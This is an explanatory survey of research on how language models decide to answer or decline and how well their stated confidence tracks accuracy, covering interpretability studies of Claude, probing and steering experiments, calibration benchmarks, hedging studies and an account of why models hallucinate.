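Post-training also teaches models to decline some questions. Anthropic researchers studied what makes Claude 3.5 Haiku answer or decline, using the same method they had used to trace how it adds 36 and 59. One test case was Michael Batkin, a name the model does not recognise. Outside the chat format, Claude completed an unfinished sentence about which sport Batkin plays by writing "pickleball". This is a reasonable prediction of text, since such a sentence nearly always ends with a sport. When a user asked the same question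 in a chat, the model apologised and wrote that it could find no definitive record of him.

A group of "can't answer" features in the model pushes its response towards an apology. Other features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant switch this group on, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names make the group more active. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group and let the model answer "basketball" when asked which sport he plays.

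The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. When they boosted the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, Claude named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features during the question about Jordan, it sometimes answered with words that suggest uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical".

The same mechanism can cause hallucinations. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one on image recognition that he did not write. Several "known entity" features were weakly active, presumably because his name is common in the training text. They helped to suppress the "can't answer" group even though the model had no particular paper of his to name. Claude declined to answer when the researchers suppressed the "known entity" features strongly enough. It also declined, without any intervention,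 when asked about a less famous researcher. The features that let an answer through therefore track how familiar the subject is, and the model can recognize a person without knowing their papers.

This account is incomplete. Turning on the features for unfamiliar names did not make Claude decline the question about Jordan. The interventions that worked also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

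Another group of researchers found similar signals for known and unknown entities, and used them to make a model refuse questions about entities it recognised and invent attributes for ones it didn't. They identified the signals in a pretrained model, but the same signals also controlled refusals in the chat version. Post-training therefore seems to have linked refusal to an existing signal of familiarity. The signals also disrupted attention heads that normally carry facts about an entity to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

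### Two separate directions

A percentage should follow a model's chance of being right more closely than a yes-or-no choice to decline. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for a signal of that chance inside Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They used questions from MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU, TriviaQA (trivia) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

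Each model answered each question 50 times, which gave its share of right answers. A linear probe then predicted this share from the network's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results, so its weights define a direction in the space of activations. In pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the model's accuracy, although the prompt never mentioned confidence.

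A second probe predicted the confidence that the model would state, using prompts that asked it to rate its chances without solving the problem. Both probes worked, but their directions had almost nothing in common. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{w_{\text{acc}} \cdot w_{\text{conf}}}{\lVert w_{\text{acc}}\rVert\,\lVert w_{\text{conf}}\rVert}$$

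A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they are opposite. The cosine between these directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Two random directions in 4,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4000}$, or 0.016, so these directions are about as unrelated as random ones, rather than opposed.

Two probes at right angles can still give similar readings if the activations along their directions tend to rise and fall together. There may also be many directions that predict accuracy, and a probe finds only one, so Miao and Ungar extracted ten directions for each quantity. The two sets were 76 to 80 degrees apart on average, depending on the layer, compared with about 79 degrees for random sets.

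The results were less clear when the researchers found the directions by subtracting the average activations for low confidence from those for high confidence, and did the same for accuracy. These directions overlapped somewhat, with a cosine of up to 0.26. When the prompt asked the model to rate its confidence and also solve the problem, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the activity of problem-solving interferes with the rating. But that prompt asks for the rating first, and they took the activations before the model had written any working, so the instruction to solve the problem must have been enough to cause the reversal.

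They next tested whether the confidence direction affects what the model writes. For each question, they subtracted the model's average activations when it stated low confidence from those when it stated high confidence, and they averaged the differences to get a steering vector $\hat{v}$. As the model generated its rating, they added a multiple of this vector to the activations $h$ in one layer:

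$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\,\hat{v}$$

Mistral's average stated confidence on MATH was 65% without steering, 23% at $\alpha = -0.75$ and 99% at $\alpha = 0.75$. Vectors derived from MATH also worked on the other three question sets, though only weakly in Qwen. Vectors from the pretrained models worked in the post-trained ones, so post-training had not removed the direction.

To repair the calibration, Miao and Ungar used the accuracy probe to set a target confidence for each question, then chose the $\alpha$ that would bring the stated confidence to that target. On MATH, expected calibration error fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. The model states its confidence in a separate run, so the steering doesn't change its solutions. But the steering only makes the model state a number that the probe has already produced, so a developer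 with access to the activations could show users that number directly. The experiment is more valuable as evidence that the confidence direction controls the model's stated confidence.

### What a probe's success shows

A probe can separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones much better than the model's stated confidence does. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B 1,000 trivia questions, and the model stated near-maximum confidence for about 98% of its answers. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, barely above chance, while the best of six linear probes reached 0.837. Even a simple measure of how widely the model spread its probability over possible first tokens reached 0.701.

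Miao and Ungar conclude from such gaps that the model has the knowledge but fails to express it. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a probe is a second model trained on graded answers. It may learn that the first model often gets questions about obscure films wrong, which an outsider could also infer from the question. In that case, the probe measures question difficulty, and the first model has no special access to its own abilities.

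In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, reflects only how difficult a question is. They trained two models, A and B, to predict P(IK). The models had the same design but different pretraining data. The researchers then looked at trivia questions that only one of the models got right. If P(IK) reflected only difficulty, both models should have given these questions the same scores.

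| | Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| Average P(IK) from A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Average P(IK) from B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model's P(IK) was five to seven percentage points higher than the other's on the questions that it alone got right, so a small part of the signal is specific to the model. In a second test, the researchers trained both models to predict A's successes, and both had an AUROC of 0.863. B was better at predicting its own successes, with an AUROC of 0.872 against A's 0.846 on the same task.

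As with the running sum in multiplication, a probe's success doesn't prove that the network uses the information the probe detects. Miao and Ungar report interventions only along the direction for stated confidence, so their results don't show whether the accuracy signal influences anything the model writes. There is better evidence that Claude uses its "known entity" features, because boosting them turned an apology into an invented answer. But those features respond to familiarity, which is a much cruder guide to correctness.

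Stated confidence probably carries information too. Cacioli cites a 2026 finding by Kumaran and colleagues that models compute their confidence while they generate the answer, store it at positions next to the answer, and retrieve it when a user asks for it. The stored signal also predicts stated confidence better than the answer's token probabilities alone. Something may therefore distort the signal before it reaches the output.

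### Components that raise confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a network that raise stated confidence when the answer is wrong. They studied the post-trained versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B on MMLU and on two sets of factual questions, PopQA and NQOpen. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99.

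Because the rating can be any of a hundred numbers, the researchers needed one quantity to trace. They took the network's raw scores $z_c$ for the first token of each number and subtracted the average for a set of low numbers $L$, between 0 and 30, from the average for a set of high numbers $H$, between 70 and 99:

$$D = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{c \in H} z_c - \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{c \in L} z_c$$

They then replaced the model's wrong answer with the right one, kept the rest of the conversation the same, and measured how $D$ changed. They set aside the cases where the right answer raised the model's confidence and kept those where it sharply lowered it. The components they found therefore explain one kind of overconfidence, not every wrong answer. The excluded cases involved a different set of components.

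In Qwen, the important components were mostly feed-forward networks in layers 24 to 35 of 36. In Llama, they were feed-forward networks and two attention heads in the middle and later layers. About eight of the top ten components were the same on all three sets of questions. When the researchers removed the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, $D$ fell by 74% to 79%.

These components seem to raise confidence in whatever the model itself answered, whether or not it is true. Qwen answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, but the right answer was "politician". The researchers replaced Qwen's answer with alternatives including the right one, a plausible wrong one ("priest") and an absurd one ("board game"). Over many such questions, the right answer lowered $D$ by 8.5 on average, a plausible wrong one by 7.7 and an unrelated one by 8.7. Only three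 of the top ten components were also among the top ten that retrieve facts for the answer.

Zhao and colleagues tried two repairs on the top ten components. One replaced the components' activity with a fixed average. The other subtracted part of an "overconfidence" vector from their activity, much like Miao and Ungar's steering. The table gives the expected calibration error over all questions, including those the model got right. It also includes results for Platt scaling where available. This standard method doesn't change the network. It uses graded answers to fit a curve that converts stated confidence into a more accurate figure.

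| Model and questions | No repair | Fixed average | Best steering | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.295 | 0.111 | – |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.374 | 0.103 | 0.016 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.261 | 0.188 | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.088 | 0.036 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.166 | 0.074 | 0.026 |

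Steering lowered the error in all six cases. In a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, the error on PopQA fell from 0.647 to 0.068. These are the best results from several steering strengths tried on the same questions, so they are somewhat optimistic. Platt scaling did better wherever the researchers compared the two. They present the improvement mainly as further evidence that they found the right components.

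A low calibration error can also hide a loss of discrimination, the ability of the ratings to separate right answers from wrong ones. For Llama on PopQA, stronger steering lowered the calibration error from 0.063 to 0.020 but raised the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. Steering affects only the rating, so the answers were the same in both cases. Since the Brier score got worse despite better calibration, discrimination most likely declined. Zhao and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would show whether it did.

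### An answer in the model's own turn

The chat template gives a model another cue about whose answer it is judging by labeling who wrote each message. Kadavath and colleagues noted that in plain pretraining text, a model has no explicit way to distinguish its own words from someone else's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether the label matters. They showed each model a question with an answer, placed in either the model's own message or the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct.

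The models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared in their own message than when it appeared in the user's. Across the six models on MMLU, the average difference was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for a stated percentage and 27 for a choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". In a smaller test, GPT-5.2 showed differences of 8, 11 and 22 points. The effect also appeared on word problems, on questions about common misconceptions, and on MMLU without answer options. A model that simply deferred to the user would show the opposite pattern.

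Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an "ownership bias" and suggest that the model treats having given an answer as a reason to trust it. But on MMLU they put each of the four options into the model's message, including those it would never have chosen, so most of these answers were only labelled as the model's own. The prompts also differed slightly in wording, such as "your answer" versus "the answer". The label can't be the only influence, because Zhao and colleagues also put the replacement answers in the model's message, and confidence in them dropped.

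Only one of the four options can be right, so a consistent model's confidence in them would add up to 100%. The average total was 198% to 315%, depending on how the researchers asked, when the answers were in the model's own message, and 135% to 243% when they were in the user's message.

This suggests that copying the model's answer into a new user message and asking for the confidence there is an easy fix that doesn't require access to the network's internals. On MMLU, this lowered expected calibration error by an average of 0.10 for P(True), 0.18 for percentages and 0.26 for phrases. The totals above 100% show that much of the overconfidence remains.

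### Training the words to follow the signal

Steering has to happen every time the model runs, so Cacioli tried to train Gemma 3 4B to state better confidence by itself. He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set a target confidence between 5% and 95% based on how many were right. His preregistered plan kept only questions where the model's most common answer was correct. He did this to avoid training the model on false answers, but it also removed nearly all the examples of low confidence. The model learned to state 95% confidence for almost every answer, and the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

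When Cacioli put the other questions back, AUROC rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions. A control model that he trained on the same targets in shuffled order stayed at chance. On MMLU, which was not part of the training, AUROC improved less, from 0.535 to 0.616. He had not planned this second experiment, and he describes it as exploratory and in need of replication.

The retrained model gave either 5% or 95% as its confidence in nearly every trivia answer. Answers it marked 95% were right 77% of the time, and those it marked 5% were right 22% of the time. The two errors nearly cancel, so average confidence matched accuracy even though each confidence level was off by more than 17 points. The training also changed the model's answers, and its accuracy on the trivia questions fell from 57.2% to 49.7%.

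## How far a model's stated confidence can be trusted

Users can decide how far to rely on an answer by asking the model for its confidence as a percentage or noticing whether the answer sounds unsure. Most can't read the model's activations or retrain it. Researchers test these signals by comparing the confidence expressed in many answers with how often those answers are correct. In most tests stated confidence is too high on average, but the size of the error varies so much with the questions that no single figure describes a model.

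### Two hundred private questions

ConfidenceBench, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues released in July 2026, has 50 questions of each of four kinds. Spatial questions require picturing a scene. One, for example, asks where a marble ends up when it is put in a mug with a hole in the bottom and the mug is turned upside down on a table. Mathematics questions take several steps, and one rounding error leads to a wrong option. Word-lookup questions ask, for example, for the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel. "Unknowable" questions concern facts such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The first author wrote all 200 questions without a language model and kept them private, so they are unlikely to be in models' training data.

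Fifteen models answered every question three times. The prompt defined 100 as complete certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among the four options. One human volunteer answered the same questions in the same format. The table shows the volunteer and nine of the models. The last column gives $a(1-a)$, the Brier score that a model with accuracy $a$ would get by always reporting $a$ as its confidence.

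| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score at constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
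| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Five models scored worse than the random-guessing baseline of 0.1875. Because that baseline depends on a guesser's low accuracy, the last column is a fairer standard. By that standard, Claude Opus 4.1's confidence was still informative, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 would have done about as well by giving their average accuracy as their confidence on every answer. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse. It gave nearly all of its answers a confidence near 25% or between 80% and 100%, and its high confidence had little connection with whether an answer was right.

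The best models were instead underconfident on unknowable questions. They usually stated 25% confidence but were right more often than that. The options may not have been equally likely, in which case general knowledge about kiosks could have helped a little. The prompt had also told the models which number to give for a guess. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question.

GPT-5 Nano declined or gave an unreadable answer 18.7% of the time, and most refusals of word-lookup questions were about copyright. Scoring these refusals as random guesses may penalise a model that remembers a novel accurately but declines to quote it.

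### One volunteer and older studies of people

The top two models' lead of 0.002 over the volunteer is too small to mean anything, since their scores varied between runs with standard deviations of 0.006 and 0.012. The volunteer did best relative to the score that constant confidence would have earned, shown in the last column. The volunteer's Brier score was about 50% lower than that, compared with 44% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 and 28% lower for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

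Part of this reduction is easy to get, because the kiosk question is obviously harder than a sum. The volunteer got 88% of the mathematics questions right, 92% of the spatial ones, 56% of the word lookups and 28% of the unknowable ones. (These figures average 66%, although the paper reports an overall accuracy of 70.5%.) Using each category's percentage as the confidence for every question in it would give a Brier score of about 0.157. The volunteer scored lower, at 0.105, so the ratings must also have separated right answers from wrong ones within the categories. Internet access probably helped, because a person knows when they have found the right page or run out of the one minute allowed per question. One volunteer tested under these conditions can't represent people in general.

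Larger comparisons of models' confidence with people's are older or less direct. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) cites two studies. Cash and colleagues (2025) tested people and models on trivia and on interpreting drawings, and found that the models' confidence was typically at least as accurate as people's. Xu and colleagues compared models with published results on people and found that the models' confidence varied less with the difficulty of the question. Average people are a low standard, since most are poorly calibrated, and Barkan and colleagues suggest comparing models with the small minority who are well calibrated.

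### Too sure on hard questions, too unsure on easy ones

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study of 11 models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. This gap depends on the mix of questions. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test and on spotting false answers. They were mostly underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them.

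Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people show the same hard-easy effect. Noise alone can produce it, without any wish to sound impressive. If confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, it changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

Question sets differ in many ways besides difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test that changes little else. In LifeEval, the model learns a person's sex and an age the person has reached, guesses the age at death, and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the correct probability for a guess $k$ and a margin $r$:

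$$P = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i$$

Here $S_i$ is the chance that such a person lives to age $i$, and $q_i$ is the chance that someone who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. With a margin of one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the true chance was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their confidence averaged 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%. The true chance therefore rose by 82 points, but confidence rose by only 46. On a straight line through these two results, the models would be overconfident when the true chance is below about 66% and underconfident above it.

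The best possible guesses would succeed 56.8% of the time on average, and every model except the smallest was within four percentage points of that, so the errors were mostly in the models' stated confidence. However, LifeEval is an unusual task, and some models may have seen the life tables in training.

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions across many subjects. Models state a confidence with each answer, which the organisers use to compute a root-mean-square calibration error, according to Scale AI's leaderboard for the exam. This resembles ECE but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging, so large gaps count for more. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the exam and corrected many of its faulty questions and answers. The table shows results on the text-only questions, with calibration error on a scale from 0 to 100.

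| Model | Accuracy, original | Calibration error, original | Accuracy, corrected | Calibration error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 40 | 46.8% | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 45 | 43.3% | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 55 | 38.8% | 46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 56 | 48.2% | 49 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 56 | 36.4% | 46 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 66 | 38.2% | 57 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 73 | 29.0% | 63 |

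If an exam's answer key is wrong, a model that is confidently right looks overconfident. When Zhai and colleagues corrected the wording or answers of some exam questions, GPT-5.2's accuracy on those questions rose from 14% to 52% and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28. Over the whole exam, the corrections reduced calibration error by 7 to 10 points, but most of it remained. Some of the remaining error may still come from the exam, because 689 questions were left unresolved. However, the researchers, who work at Qwen's developer, Alibaba, used language models to help find and fix errors, which may have biased some corrections towards answers that models give.

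Claude Opus 4.6 is slightly underconfident on ConfidenceBench and poorly calibrated on Humanity's Last Exam. Calibration depends on the type of question as well as its difficulty. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.033 and 0.022, respectively, on multiple-choice questions about how a scientific result would come about. On questions about whether an advance would prove feasible, every model tested was overconfident, with an ECE between 0.16 and 0.31.

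Two later tests suggest that the problem persists in newer models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of AI agents that answer questions, models routinely stated 90% to 100% confidence and were right far less often. GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all its answers in that range, so a user could hardly sort them by confidence, while Claude Fable 5 spread its answers more widely. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) gave six leading models a narrower task, judging an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence either didn't help identify the right answers or tended to be higher for wrong ones. Average confidence also differed greatly between models, so a high number mostly reflected which model gave it.

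### Do size and reasoning help?

On ConfidenceBench, the larger model within a family and generation usually had the better (lower) Brier score. More reasoning effort also helped, up to a point. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort, while its accuracy stayed between 75% and 77%. These differences in score are only slightly larger than the variation between runs. Newer models did not always score better, as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than both Gemini 2.5 models.

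Michael and colleagues found a much bigger advantage for reasoning models on LifeEval:

| LifeEval average | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of success | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with true chance | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Confidence a multiple of 5% | 61% | 91% |

Reasoning is only one of several differences between the reasoning and chat models. The chat models included small and old ones such as Claude Haiku 3, which stated 79.8% on average when the true figure was 53.0%. LifeEval also suits reasoning models unusually well, because a model that can write out its working can estimate the probability from what it knows about mortality. A model can't similarly calculate the chance that a piece of code contains a mistake, and Barkan and colleagues found reasoning models no better than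 others on coding tasks.

The stated confidence of small reasoning models can also be very unreliable. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, tested three open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the models' responses stated a confidence below 50%, and most wrong answers were given with high confidence.

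An obvious remedy is to reward good calibration in training. One existing method gives a response the reward

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. The second term is the Brier penalty, so honest confidence earns the most. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not improve. The model had learned to shift its usual numbers towards its average accuracy without learning which answers deserved less.

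They trace this to how reinforcement learning works. The model learns only from responses it actually produces. If it states confidence $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the update to that choice is proportional to

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating $c_i$ and $J$ is the model's average expected reward. Suppose 20% would be the right confidence for a hard problem. If the model states 20% once in a thousand attempts, $\pi_i$ is 0.001 and the lesson barely registers, however large the reward. After this training, the model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easy one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Wang and colleagues improved both calibration and discrimination by first fine-tuning the model on examples that covered the whole range of confidence evenly. With that start, all five reinforcement learning methods they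 tried gave better results.

### When nobody asks for a number

People rarely ask a chatbot for a percentage. They judge its confidence from the wording, so an "I think" or a "might" could serve as a warning. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested whether such hedges do so in a preregistered study of five open models: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B and Nemotron 3 Super. They put 142 factual questions to each model in two versions. One was complete, such as a question about which tribe Geronimo led, while the other left out the subject and asked only which tribe "this chief" belonged to.

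The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge, with a range from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but hedging separated wrong answers from right ones only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.56, mostly because hedges were rare. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. If we draw one wrong and one right answer at random, only the wrong one is hedged in about 22% of cases and only the right one in about 8%. In the remaining 70%, either both are hedged or neither is, so hedging doesn't help tell them apart.

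When the subject was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of questions, with little difference between models. They answered the rest, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions. Wrong answers to the incomplete questions contained hedges about as often as other wrong answers, and only 5.7% of all answers to those questions mentioned an assumption or the missing context. A user who forgot to name the chief would usually get no sign that the model had picked one. Whether models should decline more often depends on what tests and training reward.

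The setup may have encouraged the models to answer without hedging, because the researchers told them to answer "accurately and concisely" and hedges add words. The researchers also set reasoning to the lowest available level or switched it off, and tested no closed commercial models. They counted answers with mild qualifiers such as "likely" and "generally" as unhedged, along with flat statements. Only 2.1% of wrong answers used strong words such as "definitely".

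The two raters at first agreed only moderately on how to score hedges, then reread the definitions and rescored all the hedges. Both had also marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, and Sadi and colleagues relabelled 247 responses after an audit. Fourteen of the questions referred to answer options that the models never saw. Excluding these questions lowered the error rates, but answers to incomplete questions were still wrong much more often.

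### Predicting success before trying

So far the model has rated answers it already had, but someone about to give it a task needs to know in advance how likely it is to succeed. Barkan and colleagues gave models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 short Python tasks. In one run, the model estimated its chance of solving each task without attempting it, after a warning that failure would be a very costly mistake. In another, it tried to solve the task.

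Every model overestimated its success rate. Most did better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they wouldn't. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to make this distinction better, but there was no such trend among the Llama or GPT models. The researchers had to turn reasoning off because a model could otherwise have solved the task in its hidden reasoning before predicting whether it would succeed. The results may therefore understate what these models can do in normal use.

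Overconfidence was far larger in a test with open mathematical problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two sessions. It stated a probability for each on 12 August 2026, and copies of the model worked on them until 1 September. Removing problems that were already solved or badly stated left 87. The model's probabilities implied about 54 solutions, but it found nine. All nine have computer-checked proofs, though some assume certain geometric facts.

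| Stated chance | Problems | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0% |

The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that stating 50% for every problem would have given. Stating the true success rate each time would have given about 0.09. The confidence ratings were much better at ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. The 17 problems rated 75% or higher contained four of the nine solutions, so a mathematician with limited time would have done well to start there. However, with nine successes, the AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.1, and several solutions used the same idea, which weakens the evidence further.

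The test's design also widens the gap. If a model's estimates are noisy, choosing only the problems with high estimates will select many whose estimates are too high. The test doesn't show whether the model was too pessimistic when its estimates were below 50%. Still, selection is little excuse for a gap this large if someone uses the model in the same way, because they would also pick the problems that look promising.

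### One-dollar contracts

An inflated estimate does harm when someone acts on it. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering models a series of nine contracts, each for one Python task. A model that accepted earned $1 for correct code and lost $1 for incorrect code, and a model that declined gained and lost nothing. If the chance of success is $p$, the expected profit from accepting is

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot(-1) = 2p - 1$$

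which is positive when $p$ is above 50%. The researchers built 512 series from tasks that all the models could solve and tasks that none could, in equal proportions. Accepting everything and declining everything both gave an average profit of zero, while perfect judgement would have earned 50 cents per contract.

The models' decisions agreed with their own estimates. For each running total of profit $w$, the researchers looked for a threshold $p_T$ such that the model accepted contracts above it and declined those below. Such a threshold correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. At the threshold, a rational agent doesn't care which way it decides, so its utility $u$, the value it places on having a given amount of money, must satisfy

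$$p_T\,u(w+1) + (1-p_T)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

Suppose a model with no profit yet accepts a one-dollar bet only when the chance of winning is above 70%. If we set $u(0)=0$ and $u(1)=1$, the equation gives $u(-1) = -0.7/0.3$, or about −2.3. The model acts as though losing a dollar were more than twice as bad as winning one is good. All the models were risk-averse in this sense, and their utility always rose with money.

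The poor decisions came from the models' estimates of their chances of success. If a model estimates its chance at 80%, the expected gain from a contract is 60 cents, and accepting is the right decision given that estimate. If its true chance is 50%, it will make nothing on average. The claim that the models decided rationally needs some care, though, because they wrote the estimate and the decision on the same line, and the decision may simply have followed from the number before it. The instructions also told them to decline any contract they were not confident about, which would make even a risk-neutral model require a higher chance of success before accepting.

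After each accepted contract, the model was told whether its code had passed, and the earlier contracts stayed in the conversation. The instructions also said that failing an accepted contract was a sign of overconfidence. Some models used this information to improve. Claude Sonnet 3.5 at first accepted far too many contracts, but by the fifth it was accepting about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting at almost the same rate and earned roughly nothing. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved a good deal, while the larger Claude Opus 4 did worse than any of the Sonnets.

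Even the improved models remained overconfident, predicting success on more than half of the tasks. Their discrimination improved only slightly, and Sonnet 3.5's didn't improve at all. They accepted fewer contracts because their thresholds were high, so a small drop in stated confidence pushed many contracts below them. The models' confidence already ranked the contracts usefully, but their cut-off was too lenient. A company that knows a model's record could set a stricter cut-off itself, without relying on the model to learn from failure.

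### Confidence during a long task

As a model works through a long task, it gets more evidence about how well it is doing. In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic about 500 real software problems from the SWE-bench Verified test. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or editing a file, and after each call it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding.

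Most models' confidence estimates did not become more accurate as the work progressed. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became substantially less so. For the Sonnet models, AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates the problems a model solves from those it fails, rose in the early steps and later fell below its starting point. Their confidence rose quickly on the problems they went on to solve, then slowly caught up on the ones they would fail. For most of the OpenAI models, confidence became modestly better at separating the two groups. The four reasoning setups, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did no better than the others.

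The rise in confidence fits other evidence. The studies by Cash and by Xu both found that many models were more overconfident after answering than before. Models also trust an answer more when it appears in their own message. A partly finished solution may also raise a model's confidence, because everything it has written so far supports the approach it chose.

After each model had submitted its work, the researchers asked it to estimate once more whether it had fixed the problem. For several Sonnet models, this estimate separated successes from failures much better than the estimates they had given during their final steps. The estimates made after submission were still too high, however.

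## Why models guess instead of saying they do not know

In May 2025, four researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The different dates suggest that the model had no date stored, so it should have declined to answer.

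In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why models guess instead of saying they do not know. Pretraining produces a model that fills gaps with plausible guesses, and the tests that developers use to compare models then reward guessing. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. A revised version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

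### Judging a text and producing one

The argument about pretraining is based on a comparison between writing valid text and recognising it. Any language model can be used to recognise valid text, because it assigns a probability to every text, and we can accept those above some threshold and reject the rest. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model that seldom writes errors must also be good at recognising valid text in this way. So if nothing in the training data makes it possible to recognise valid text well, a calibrated model will write errors.

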